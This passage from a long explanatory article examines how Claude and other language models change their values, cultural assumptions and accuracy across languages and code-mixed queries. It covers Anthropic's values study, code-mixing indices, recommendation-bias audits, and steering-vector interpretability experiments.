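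Claude's replies differed most between languages in whether they favoured warmth or rigour, and candour or execution. In Hindi and Arabic, they contained more polite language, humour and praise for the person's ideas. In English and Russian, Claude more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. In Dutch, Claude showed candour by admitting errors.

These positions are relative to the average of the whole sample. Claude's replies in Hindi are warmer than average, but they don't necessarily contain more warmth than rigour. The average also doesn't reflect actual usage, because each language supplied the same number of conversations regardless of how many people use it.

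Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality. How much this matters depends on whether the extra warmth in the Hindi reply replaces criticism. If the reply includes every criticism in the Russian one and adds some encouragement, the user loses nothing. If it leaves out a mistake in the cash-flow forecast, she may take a bad plan to the bank. Either Hindi reply could be closer to the warm end of the axis than the Russian one, so its position alone does not show whether criticism was left out.

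The other axes need similar care. According to The Decoder, more deference tended to come with less caution, and more warmth with less rigour, but candour and execution could occur in the same conversation, as could depth and brevity. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026), a commentary by a product manager who works on multilingual AI, concludes that in Indonesian, Claude carries out requests without mentioning its own uncertainty, but the study supports only a tendency in that direction.

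### The size of the differences

The four axes capture 15 percent of the variation in the values Claude expressed. The Decoder specifies that this means the variation left after the controls. It is a respectable share for so few axes, since if the 339 labels were unrelated and varied equally, any four axes would capture only about

4 / 339 ≈ 1.2%.

But the axes leave out 85 percent of the variation, and languages may differ there too. The axes also mostly describe how Claude responds, such as how warmly or cautiously. They do not show whether Claude gives more weight to family duty in Hindi than in English. The study therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the small shifts between individualist and collectivist advice found in the controlled experiments.

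Anthropic's text gives numerical sizes for the differences between models but describes those between languages only in words. It calls the differences between models "small relative to the variation across conversations". On the axis from deference to caution, Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 standard deviations from the overall average on the deferential side, Opus 4.6 was 0.09 on the same side, and Opus 4.7 was 0.24 on the cautious side. The model thus accounts for roughly

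(0.14² + 0.09² + 0.24²) / 3 ≈ 0.03

or 3 percent of the variation on that axis. If the positions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than one with Sonnet 4.6 about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Languages would typically have to lie about 0.45 standard deviations from the average, nearly twice as far as Opus 4.7 does here, for the query language to explain even 20 percent of the variation on an axis. If the differences are smaller than that, a user's language is a weak predictor of how warm or cautious any particular reply will be.

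Statistical significance doesn't help much here because the sample is so large. With about 15,500 conversations per language, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations between two languages would be significant if the conversations were independent, but a user wouldn't notice a difference that small.

### Real requests and uncontrolled comparisons

Real conversations avoid several weaknesses of the experiments. Users wrote in their own words, so machine translation could not distort their questions. They asked about their own concerns rather than ten dilemmas or 60 topics that a researcher had picked, and they could reply when an answer missed the point. The study shows that differences between languages also appear in ordinary use, at least on average.

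No two requests in real conversations are the same, so the differences between languages could still partly reflect what people ask for, even with the controls. hilaryan's claim that the controls rule this out is too strong. Two users may both ask for feedback on a business plan and express the same values, but one has a rough idea for a food stall and the other has a finished document for investors. A good adviser would probably encourage the first and question the second. If rough ideas are more common in Hindi and finished documents in Russian, some of the difference in warmth would remain after the controls.

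Researchers could test this by translating a sample of the Hindi requests into Russian and a sample of the Russian requests into Hindi, then having Claude answer both versions of each request. The translations might introduce errors, but the content of the requests would otherwise be the same.

People who speak several languages also choose which one to write in. Students in Curaçao and Aruba used their local languages more when they talked about food and traditions. Similarly, an engineer in Bengaluru may write to Claude in English at work and in Hindi about her family. The Hindi conversations therefore represent people who chose Hindi on particular occasions, not Hindi speakers in general.

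The study's results by language also group Hindi speakers in Delhi with those in London. If nine in ten Hindi conversations came from India, the average for Hindi would look almost the same whether or not Claude adapted to the Londoners. Anthropic lists geographic region, age and profession among the signals that may influence Claude's replies, and leaves them to future work. The study therefore shows how Claude usually responds in a language, but not whether those responses suit a diaspora user who writes in it.

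### Claude as the judge of Claude

Sonnet 4.6, which labelled the replies, is also one of the three models in the study. It might apply the labels differently to its own replies than to those of the Opus models, which would distort the comparison between models more than the one between languages. It might also apply them differently in Hindi than in English, which would directly distort the comparison between languages.

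For example, Hindi has a polite form of "you" that English lacks. If the labelling model treated this routine politeness as a sign of warmth, Claude would appear warmer in Hindi even when the two replies gave the same assessment in an equally friendly tone. A small bias would be enough. Suppose that a label correctly applies to 30 percent of conversations in both languages, but the model attaches it to 35 percent of the Hindi ones. The apparent difference on that label is

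0.05 / √(0.30 × 0.70) ≈ 0.11 standard deviations,

about the size of some of the differences between models.

The Decoder reports that Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages. A conversation should keep the same labels when translated, so this is a suitable test for language bias. However, it did not cover all 20 languages, and Anthropic does not rule out some remaining bias.

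Anthropic also argues that the method measures something real because the results match how its staff and users describe the models. Sonnet 4.6, for instance, has a reputation for warmth. The Decoder objects that many of these descriptions come from Anthropic, so the match is not an independent check. The match also provides little evidence about the languages, since the descriptions are of the models in general, not of how Claude behaves in Hindi or Indonesian.

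### What the control for users' values removes

Controlling for the values that users express makes the comparison fairer in one respect but less complete in another. Anthropic had found in its 2025 research that Claude is disproportionately likely to mirror a user's values. Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28.2 percent of conversations in that study, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic just analyzed 700000 Claude conversations*.

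Suppose that Claude's replies are 0.30 standard deviations warmer in Hindi than in English, and that 0.12 of this arises because people who write in Hindi express more warmth themselves and Claude mirrors it. After the control, the study would report only

0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18.

The smaller figure is the right measure of whether Claude responds differently when users express the same values in another language. The larger one is closer to what users experience, and it also matters for bicultural people, whose own values may shift somewhat when they change language. If the nurse in Vienna writes more about obligations to her parents when she uses Turkish, and Claude follows her lead, the control would remove this part of the difference, even though the language may have caused it.

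The control could also distort the result in longer conversations, because Claude's replies influence how users write. Someone who receives a warm reply may write more warmly in the next message. Claude's behaviour would then have caused part of what the researchers treat as the user's own values.

### An unknown cause

Anthropic says it does not know which properties of its training data cause the differences. It suggests that training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with more data. The type of text may also matter, for example if professional writing makes up an unusually large share of the data in some languages. The study did not test either idea.

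Some press reports went further than the study. The Indian Express' *Claude is warmer in Hindi, more rigorous in English* says that the values vary because the training data differs, but also quotes Anthropic's more cautious wording. The Week's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* summarizes Tran (2026) and says that Claude in Arabic showed greater warmth "than other language models", but the study compared Claude in Arabic only with Claude in other languages.

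Anthropic is also unsure how much of the variation is desirable. The warmth in Hindi may suit the conversational norms of people who write in it, or Claude may follow its intended behaviour less closely in Hindi than in English. Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants Claude to express, does not specify how those values should vary between languages. The study did not survey users' preferences, or measure whether they trusted Claude more or made better decisions.

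### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Only Anthropic has ready access to a sample like this, and it has a commercial interest in how Claude appears. Saffron Huang, one of its researchers, told VentureBeat in 2025 that she hoped other AI companies would study their own models' values similarly. Outsiders could apply the method to WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, though its users may differ from those of Claude.ai.

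In a controlled test conducted outside Anthropic, Pourdavood (2026, *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*) gave Claude Sonnet 55 items from the World Values Survey, both as survey questions and as realistic requests for advice. Pourdavood compared the results with human data from 90 countries, a benchmark that Anthropic's four axes lack.

The magazine The Argument asked several chatbots about values in Hindi, Arabic, Chinese, English, French and Spanish. In all six languages, they strongly disagreed that a son's education should come before a daughter's or that men make better leaders. The answers overall were mostly liberal and secular in every language, with exceptions on other questions. This is compatible with Anthropic's findings, because a chatbot can reject the same claim in Hindi and Russian but do so more gently in Hindi.

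## Queries that mix languages

A study that compares Hindi with English has to assign each query to one of the two, but many people write in both at once. *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026), an audit of salary and pricing advice for Indian users, cites an estimate that Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, makes up about 60 percent of posts by Hindi speakers on the social network X. Such a mixture gives a model more evidence about the writer's background than either language alone, but it still may not reveal where the writer lives.

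### Forms of mixing

People can switch languages between turns, between sentences or within a sentence. The nurse in Vienna might ask about parental leave in Turkish and send her next question in German. She might also explain her situation in Turkish and add a sentence in German about a form from her employer. Within a sentence, the change can be as small as one word. *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency in Code-Mixed vis-a-vis Indian Languages using IndicKLAR* (2026) gives the example "Bharat ki rajdhani kya hai?" ("What is the capital of India?"), in which the English word *capital* can replace *rajdhani*.

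Communities differ in which language supplies the grammar when they mix languages (the matrix language). For *CS-Sum*, a test of how well models summarise mixed conversations, Suresh, Surana and colleagues (2025) had native speakers rewrite English dialogues in mixed language. Tamil was usually the matrix language in the Tamil-English dialogues, while the Mandarin-English and Malay-English ones were more balanced.

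People who mix languages may also romanise their text, writing a language such as Hindi in Latin letters. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* that this is common when people mix English with Hindi, Bengali, Marathi or Urdu, mainly because it is easier to type. Writers who mix English with Chinese, Japanese or Korean usually keep the original script. *Indi-RomCoM* (Das, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Yeh loan ke liye mujhe kya karna padega?" ("What do I have to do to get this loan?"). Only *loan* is English, but a system that identified languages by their script would classify the whole sentence as English.

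*CSWBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of fiction that models write in Chinese and English, does not count names, established borrowings or quoted passages as switches between languages. This makes sense for a study of how people mix languages, but the excluded words can be the best clue to a user's country. If the woman in Germany pastes two sentences from her dismissal letter into a Chinese question, they do not count as a switch to German by this definition, but they are much better evidence of where she worked than anything she wrote herself.

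### The code-mixing index

Researchers often summarise the amount of mixing with the code-mixing index. In the form that Lin and Jurgens (2026) use in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, a study of models that mix languages while reasoning, it leaves out numbers and other items that belong to no language. As a percentage, it is

index = 100 × (1 − words in the largest language / words that belong to a language)

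The index is 0 for a text in one language and at most 50 for a text in two.

Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations*, asked models "Kya tum list me se 20 good restaurants drop kar sakte ho?" This means roughly "Can you drop me 20 good restaurants from the list?" Seven of the words are Hindi (*kya*, *tum*, *me*, *se*, *kar*, *sakte* and *ho*), four are English (*list*, *good*, *restaurants* and *drop*), and the number counts as neither:

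100 × (1 − 7/11) = 36.4

Even for this short question, the result depends on how one classifies a few words. The Hindi word *me*, meaning "in", is spelled like the English pronoun, so a program could easily misclassify it. *List* and *restaurant* are also common in everyday Hindi, and one could count them as borrowings.

| Way of counting | Hindi words | English words | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 7 | 4 | 36.4 |
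| *Me* mistaken for English | 6 | 5 | 45.5 |
| *List* and *restaurants* treated as Hindi | 9 | 2 | 18.2 |

Some researchers use a different formula under the same name. Winata and colleagues add the number of switches to the top of the fraction. The restaurant question has four switches if one ignores the number in it, so their formula gives it a score of 100 × (4 + 4) / 11, or about 73. Readers therefore can't compare values from two papers without checking which formula each one uses.

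The index measures how much a query mixes languages, not which languages it mixes. A query with seven English words and four Hindi ones would also score 36.4, as would one with seven Korean words and four English ones. Writing *capital* instead of *rajdhani* in the question about India raises the index from 0 to 20, although the user's background is the same. The Chinese question 我怎么申请 Arbeitslosengeld? has three Chinese words and one German one, so its index is 25. Replacing the German word with the English *benefits* would leave the index at 25 but remove the clue pointing to Germany.

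The index doesn't identify the matrix language either. Lin and Jurgens use the common shortcut of treating the language with the most words as the matrix language. The shortcut works for the restaurant question above, but not for another from the same set, "List me se 20 nice places to eat ka scene kya hai, any ideas?" It has eight English words and five Hindi ones, but its main clause follows Hindi grammar.

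### What a model could infer from a mixed query

Suppose someone sends the question about the loan and says nothing else about herself. A model could follow the matrix language, Hindi, and describe what an Indian bank would require. It might make the same inference from language to country if the question were entirely in Hindi.

The model could also treat the query as English and describe an American loan application. The Latin letters might make this more likely, and so might the language the model reasons in. Winata and colleagues found that the models they tested wrote out their reasoning in English even when most of the question was in another language. If English text about loans is mostly about American ones, a model that reasons in English may be more likely to describe them, though the finding doesn't show that the models assumed an English-speaking country.

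A more specific guess is that the user belongs to a community that mixes these two languages. The model might then suppose that she is young, lives in a large Indian city and works in an office. Each of these could be more likely than before and still be wrong. The mixture also says little about differences within the community, such as caste, religion or home region, which can affect the advice if a model thinks it knows them. Nair and colleagues gave nine models otherwise identical questions about pay and prices that differed only in one such statement about a person. They measured the gap between two answers as

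gap = difference between the two amounts / average of the two amounts

and found an average gap of 20.2 percent. The models in that audit had been told the person's background. A model that guessed it from someone's Hinglish could change its advice just as much on far weaker evidence.

The model could also avoid drawing any conclusion about the user's culture. It could reply in the same mix of languages, explain the steps common to most loans, and ask which country the bank is in. It can answer the restaurant question without identifying a country, because the user has already supplied the list.

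### The same mixture in Mumbai and London

The mixture of languages in a query is weak evidence of the user's country, as two invented examples show. A user in Mumbai writes "PAN card update karna hai, kaunse documents chahiye?" to ask which documents she needs to update her PAN card, which carries her Indian tax number. A user in London writes "Council tax reduce karna hai, kaunse documents chahiye?" to ask which documents he needs to lower his council tax, the British local tax on homes. Both queries follow Hindi grammar and have four Hindi words and four English ones, counting *PAN* as English, which gives each a code-mixing index of 50. Only the terms *PAN card* and *council tax* indicate the country.

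The loan question contains no such word. India is a sensible first guess, since figures cited by Nair and colleagues show that it had become ChatGPT's largest market by December 2025, with 73 million daily users. But if both users asked about a loan and got an Indian bank's requirements, the answer would be useless to the one in London. Even if the model got his country wrong, it could be right about his community, since he might share the other user's taste in films and festival food. If his grandparents were the ones who moved to Britain, it might be only partly right about his community too.

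The strength of mixed language as evidence of where a user lives depends on the pair of languages. English words in a Hindi or Tagalog sentence are poor evidence that the writer has emigrated, because people in Indian cities and Manila use English in everyday speech. German words in a Turkish sentence are better evidence, since few people in Turkey would use them unless they had lived in a German-speaking country. A mixture of Arabic and French could easily come from Algiers, Casablanca or Paris. A developer who wanted to use mixing as a clue would therefore need a separate estimate for each pair.

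### Restaurants and products

The recommendation tests described earlier compared one whole language with another. Venkateswaran and colleagues instead compared questions in Southern American English, Indian English and Hindi-English. They tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Mistral and OpenAI's openly available GPT-OSS.

For restaurants, each prompt contained the names of 100 Indian and 100 American restaurants from the review site Yelp, followed by a request for the best 20. There were ten questions in each of the three varieties of language, and each question came with 20 different lists, which makes

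10 questions × 3 varieties × 20 lists = 600 prompts per model.

The names were the only information about the restaurants, and the prompts included nothing about the user. The table shows how many more Indian restaurants each model put in its 20 recommendations than it did for prompts in Southern American English.

| Model | Indian English | Hindi-English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | +3.78 | +5.90 |
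| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.09 | +2.54 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | +3.08 | No significant difference |
| Mistral 7B | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| GPT-OSS 120B | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| GPT-OSS 20B | No significant difference | Fewer Indian restaurants |

For Llama 3.1 70B, a question in Hindi-English changed almost 30 percent of the list. Nearly two thirds of that effect also appeared with Indian English, which contains no Hindi. The model may have responded to any sign that the user was Indian, with Hindi words as a somewhat stronger sign than phrases such as "kindly suggest". Mistral Small responded only to the Indian English.

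The size of these effects depends on the comparison with Southern American English, which is not neutral. One question in that dialect asks for "down-home restaurants", which suggests traditional American cooking, and another asks about places for "supper". This wording could have shifted the recommendations towards American restaurants. Because the lists contained only American and Indian restaurants, such a shift would look the same as Hindi shifting the recommendations towards Indian ones. Adding a version in plain international English would help to separate the two effects.

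The lack of an effect in GPT-OSS 120B is also less certain than it looks. Venkateswaran and colleagues suggest that stronger reasoning may have helped the GPT-OSS models recognise that the questions all meant the same thing. However, they counted only answers with exactly 20 names. Their statistics seem to imply that little more than a quarter of the GPT-OSS answers about restaurants qualified, compared with over 90 percent of the Llama answers. With so few answers, they could have missed a moderate effect.

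The product prompts contained a list of items from seven categories sold by the American retailer Walmart and a request to recommend 20 to buy there that day. In Hindi-English, Llama 3.1 70B recommended more clothing, home products, and sports and exercise products, and fewer beauty and personal care products, than in either kind of English. These categories have no obvious connection with India, and someone who asks in Hindi-English what to buy at Walmart today quite likely lives in North America.

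The wording of the questions suggests another explanation, which the study did not test. Hindi verbs can show the speaker's gender, and two of the ten Hindi-English questions use forms that a man would use about himself, *sakta hoon* and *aata hoon*. Others address the chatbot as *bhai*, or "brother". The models may have inferred that the shopper was male and recommended fewer beauty products for that reason. A change of language can thus add information about the user that the English version lacks, even when the two seem to mean the same thing.

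### Misunderstanding and cultural inference

A model may give an unsuitable answer to a mixed query because it drew the wrong conclusion about the user or because it misread the question. In the restaurant question, *drop* is slang for "send" or "share". A model that misread it as "remove" might delete 20 good restaurants from the list. If the model instead returned 20 good restaurants, most of them Indian, it understood the request but probably made an assumption about the user.

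Misunderstanding does not easily explain the results for Llama 3.1 70B. If the model had misunderstood the query so badly that it picked names at random from the balanced list, it would have recommended ten Indian restaurants on average. Random picks could therefore account for the whole increase of 5.9 only if the model had recommended about four or fewer for Southern American English. The increase for Indian English also counts against this explanation, since "Could you please suggest 20 good restaurants from this list itself?" should be easy for the model to interpret.

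Questions whose answers are the same everywhere are a cleaner test of comprehension. Winata and colleagues took 1,000 difficult factual questions in English and had GPT-5.2 rewrite them in 16 varieties that mixed English with 12 other languages, including Spanish, French, Hindi, Korean and Toba Batak, a language of Indonesia. Four of the Indian languages appeared in both their own script and romanised form. Scores fell by about 11 percent on average across 11 models. GPT-4.1 dropped from 40.1 to 36.8 points out of 100, and GPT-OSS 120B from 28.3 to 22.2. Romanised text was not consistently easier or harder than the original script.

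The models did slightly better on questions that used English grammar, although native speakers found those questions the least natural. The speakers rated them 2.99 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 3.88 for questions that used the other language's grammar. A benchmark that inserts foreign words into English sentences may therefore be a little easier for models than the mixed-language queries people actually write.

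*Indi-RomCoM* tests a wider range of tasks, including arithmetic, judging the mood of product reviews and detecting toxic language. Das and colleagues rewrote 700 examples in romanised Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Tamil, each with three levels of mixing with English, for a total of 8,400 versions. The accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 was 68.7 percent in English, 63.4 percent with the lightest mixing and 61.2 percent with the heaviest. The accuracy of Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 61.4 to 54.1 percent. On average, Hindi-English was the easiest mixture and Gujarati-English the hardest. Some of the figures for smaller models look unreliable, because three models have identical scores in every condition.

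Das and colleagues conclude that more mixing makes a task harder, whereas Winata and colleagues found that denser mixing went with better scores. The index could obscure the reason for this difference because it doesn't show which language a text has more of. In the factual questions, the versions with English grammar often had the highest index, so help from English may partly explain the better scores with heavy mixing. In *Indi-RomCoM*, most of Claude's drop came at the lightest level of mixing, and heavier mixing lowered its score by only another 2.2 points.

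Neither benchmark compares mixed questions with questions entirely in the other language, so the drop could come from Hindi itself rather than the mixing. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, made this comparison with three small models. Each model had to answer a question from a given passage. Singh counted an answer as a hallucination if it shared too few words with the reference answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed this test.

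| Model | English | Hindi | Hindi-English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4 | 24.2 | 24.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.5 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.9 | Under 1 | Under 1 |

All three models did far worse in Hindi-English than in English, but no worse than in plain Hindi. Singh therefore attributes the gap mainly to Hindi. The comparison with Hindi is stronger than the one with English, because Hindi and Hindi-English used the same 2,242 questions. Only 1,190 questions were in English, so at least 1,052 of the Hindi ones had no English counterpart.

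The very low scores may exaggerate how often the models were wrong. A correct answer in English would share no words with a reference answer in Hindi, so the scoring would count it as a hallucination. Singh also produced the mixed text by replacing Hindi words with entries from a bilingual dictionary, so it lacks the slang and irregular spelling of real messages. Larger models may handle mixed text better, as the modest drop for Claude in *Indi-RomCoM* suggests.

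When a model misunderstands a conversation that mixes languages, the error can be hard to notice. Suresh and colleagues found that models wrote fluent summaries of such conversations with small errors that changed the meaning. One summary misstated who had confirmed the location of a conference and included opinions the speakers hadn't expressed, but it still scored 0.903 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity. Having the models translate the conversations into English first usually made little difference and sometimes made the summaries worse.

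To separate errors caused by difficulty with mixed language from errors caused by assuming the wrong country, a researcher could ask mixed-language questions about both universal facts and local rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mixing languages lowered accuracy by 8 points on chemistry questions and 20 points on tenancy law questions. Difficulty with the language might explain 8 of the 20 points. The other 12 could come from assuming the wrong country, though the model might also know less about local law than about chemistry. The researcher could check by recording which country's law each wrong answer described.

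### Values, assumed countries and switches midway

The comprehension benchmarks were not designed to show whether models view marriage or family duty differently when a query mixes languages. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) came closer by testing nine models on moral dilemmas in English and Chinese. The dilemmas were 847 personal conflicts from an English-language Reddit forum and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese benchmark, and the models judged whether the narrator was in the wrong. Each model read the stories in both languages and had to reason in each, so it might read a story in English and reason about it in Chinese.

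Changing the language of the reasoning shifted the verdicts by 7.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.5 for changing the language of the story. If this also holds for mixed queries, the language a model reasons in could matter more than the number of Hindi words in the query. The model might not reason in any of the user's languages. Lin and Jurgens found that questions in Hindi, Arabic and Thai often led models to reason mostly in Chinese.

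The stories themselves did not mix languages, however, so the experiment did not test how models respond to a person who switches languages. The instructions also gave models the role of "a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", which may explain some of the larger shift.

Neither the salary questions in *RupeeBias* nor Wang and Suresh's audit of public rules tests which country's rules a model assumes for a mixed query. The salary questions come in matching English and Hindi-English versions, but all of them are set in India, and the audit used only plain English and plain Chinese. The audit could easily be extended by asking about a topic such as unemployment insurance in Hindi, English and Hindi-English and recording which country's rules each answer gives. If Hindi-English produced Indian rules as often as Hindi did, the models would seem to follow the matrix language.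 If it produced mostly American rules, they would seem to treat the query as English. The results might not carry over to Spanish-English, Tagalog-English or Arabic-French, because speakers of these mixtures have different ties to the countries involved.

When a user switches languages midway through a conversation, the model should reply in the new language and still use information from earlier turns. The experiment in Curaçao and Aruba does not show how a chatbot handles a switch by default, because the researchers had told it which language to reply in. If the woman in Germany mentions in German that she works in Hamburg and then asks in Chinese when she has to register as a jobseeker, the answer should be in Chinese and give the German deadline. A test could compare this conversation with one in which she writes only in German, and count how often the model fails to take her location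 into account in each.

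## Where the language effect arises: training data, model internals and web search

A chatbot might answer the Chinese question about unemployment insurance with mainland Chinese rules because of the text it learned from, its later training, the way it processes languages, the pages it finds on the web, or instructions its provider adds. Several of these causes may act together, but each leads to different predictions.

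| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| In the training text, a language's words occur mostly near one country's institutions | The model assumes that country even without web search or hidden instructions |
| The model learned from much less text in some languages | Answers in those languages are worse, and naming the country helps little because the knowledge is missing |
| People from a few countries gave the feedback used in later training | The model's defaults change during that training |
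| The model's core processing leans on English | Answers in other languages keep the defaults of English-speaking countries |
| Web search returns pages in the query language | The sources change with the language, and the answer changes when search is on |
| The provider adds hidden localisation | The effect disappears when someone runs the model on their own machine |

Wang and Suresh found the usual language effect in models they ran themselves, so it can occur without hidden localisation. The other causes are harder to separate. Even Anthropic, which has access to Claude's training data, does not know why the values Claude expresses differ between languages.

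Observations often fit more than one prediction, so interventions, in which researchers change one thing and see whether the answer changes, are stronger evidence. The same applies inside a model. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) points out that researchers may be able to read information from a model's internal state even if that information doesn't influence the output.

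### Associations in the training text

In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) had OLMo-7B write about food and clothing in 110 cultures and checked whether the items it named were associations memorised from its training data. The model named more memorised items for cultures that appeared often in the data, and none for some rare cultures. It also favoured extremely common items regardless of the culture.

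These results fit the first two causes, but they are correlations in a single model, and they concern named cultures rather than query languages. Researchers could run a direct test by training two models that are identical except that, in one model's Chinese training text, Singaporean institutions replace the mainland ones. If that model then described Singapore's rules when asked in Chinese, the associations in the text would have caused the change.

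### Knowledge that the language does not bring out

GPT-4o answered "orange" when a user asked it in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green" when the question mentioned Japan, where most pumpkins are green. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) calls this difference the explicit–implicit localisation gap.

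They measured it in seven models with questions in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. Each question had an American and a local option, such as whether the most common alcoholic drink "around here" is whiskey or rakı. The explicit version was in English and began with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". The implicit version was in the local language and named no country. The gap is

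gap = local answers in English with the country stated − local answers in the local language with no country stated

where both terms are percentages. It was usually more than 10 points, and it reached 68 for Aya-8B, a model designed for many languages, in Bengali. Larger models did better: the gap was 35 points for the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 and 22 for the 27-billion one.

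This comparison changes both the language and the country label, so some of the gap could come from the models' weaker command of Turkish or Bengali. That is unlikely to be the main explanation, because in a second test by Veselovsky and colleagues, putting a single local word before the implicit question, such as *baklava* or *lira* for Turkey, shrank the gap dramatically in every model and language. The models evidently had much of the knowledge and could use it in the local language, but the language alone did not always prompt them to do so. The word *Arbeitslosengeld* in a Chinese question might similarly prompt a model to use German rules, although the experiment tested only words that matched the language of the question.

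The test is also scored as if language were a reliable guide to country. If someone asks in Turkish which city they probably live in, Istanbul counts as correct and Chicago as wrong, but neither is right for the nurse in Vienna. Declining to answer is arguably the best response, and GPT-4o did so for 64 percent of the questions about cities when no country was stated.

### How a steering vector changes the answer

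Veselovsky and colleagues then looked for where in Gemma 2 9B the language of a question affects the answer. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its state, which is updated at every layer. Using a technique called activation patching, the researchers ran the model on a Russian question, copied the last token's state after a given layer, and pasted it into the model's run on the English version of the question.

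One example asked whether George or Sergey is a common name "here". The English version numbered the options 1 and 2, and the Russian version labelled them A and B. Pasting states from roughly layers 23 to 30 of the Russian prompt into the English one made the model more likely to reply with the number for Sergey. A finished answer carried over from the Russian prompt would have been a letter, so the states carried a preference for Russian answers. Pasting in a state from a prompt that named the country had a stronger effect at the same layers.

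A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to the internal state to change the model's behaviour. To find one for Turkey, Veselovsky and colleagues gave the model questions with and without "I live in Turkey", then subtracted the average states at one layer:

v = average state with the country − average state without it

While the model writes a new answer, they add the vector to its state:

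new state = old state + α × v

α sets how much of v is added to the model's internal state. In a toy example with two numbers instead of thousands, the averages might be (3, 1) with the country and (1, 2) without it, so v = (2, −1). With α = 2, a state of (0, 4) becomes (4, 2), while the user's prompt stays the same.

Adding such vectors between about layers 19 and 28 made answers more local. Vectors computed from English prompts also worked in the other languages, and subtracting them made the answers more American. A vector computed only from questions about names raised the share of local answers about cities from 43 to 67 percent, so it must represent more than a list of names.

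The researchers tested whether one vector could work across cultures by averaging the vectors of four countries and applying the result to the fifth. The "universal" vector for the Turkish test was therefore made without Turkish data. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B chose the local answer from five options, each from a different culture. Guessing would score 20 percent.

| Country | Language alone | Universal vector | Country's own vector | Country stated |
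|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 41.8% | 53.7% | 71.9% | 86.3% |
| France | 23.3% | 29.2% | 30.8% | 86.0% |
| Russia | 28.6% | 56.5% | 54.2% | 91.4% |
| Turkey | 28.5% | 44.1% | 52.6% | 84.1% |
| United States | 21.9% | 37.1% | 59.6% | 84.8% |

The universal vector helped in all five cases, which suggests that part of it means something like "answer for the place this language suggests". In Turkish, it closed

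(44.1 − 28.5) / (84.1 − 28.5) ≈ 28%

of the distance between the language alone and a stated country. In French, it closed only 9 percent.

An earlier test had two options, one of them always American, and the vector improved the American results only when the researchers subtracted it. The vector could therefore have represented just "not American". With five options, adding it improved the American results too, which counts against that explanation. Still, the figures come from the best of several layers and strengths the researchers tried, and Veselovsky and colleagues describe the evidence for a universal vector as preliminary.

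Steering can also produce answers from the wrong culture. With the vector for Turkey, the model answered a request for a traditional dance with the dabke, which comes from the Levant. With the vector for Bangladesh, it described bharatanatyam, which comes from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. But stating the country made the models' stories more alike and more stereotypical. A model judge found steered stories less stereotypical than those with a stated country in four of five languages, though in Bengali the difference was tiny.

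A universal vector would not help the nurse in Vienna. It strengthens the inference from language to culture without adding information about where she lives, so it would push the answers she gets further towards Turkey.

### English-centred processing

The orange pumpkin would make sense if models worked mostly in something close to English and then translated the result, but research on model internals suggests that the process is more complicated.

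Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Language over Content*, traced the internal features that contributed to answers from the small model Gemma 2 2B. They translated 50 questions about everyday culture so that they could ask about each of seven countries in each language. The overlap between two paths through the model was

overlap = sum of the smaller weights / sum of the larger weights

where each connection has one weight in each path. For English questions about South Korea and China, the overlap was 0.17. For questions about China in English and in Chinese, it was only 0.02. The language affected the path more than the country did.

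This does not necessarily contradict the idea of a common English core, because the measure includes the steps in which the model processes the question and generates the answer, which naturally differ between languages. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports a space shared across languages. Both findings could hold if languages share the middle steps but not the first and last ones. The steering experiments intervened in the model, which Cho and colleagues did not do, and the success of English-derived vectors in other languages supports a shared component, though not necessarily an English one.

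### A default country and a false custom

A model may know a country's customs and still not use them. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries. In one, a guest hands the host a wrapped birthday present, and the model has to say what the host should do. In Indonesia, people generally do not open the present straight away.

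When the prompt named no country, the models' advice matched documented customs 22 to 26 percentage points more often for five English-speaking countries than for the rest. Naming the country reduced the difference to between 7 and 9 points. Naming the United States also changed the models' internal state less than naming any other country, even in Qwen, a Chinese model. Arif and colleagues conclude that the models default to the United States.

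All the prompts were in English, so this default may be an effect of the query language. Repeating the test in Turkish would show whether naming Turkey then changed the model's internal state least. In the five-option test, Gemma 2 9B chose the American answer to English questions only 21.9 percent of the time, which also fits poorly with a strong American default. The two tests used different models and questions, so both results could be right.

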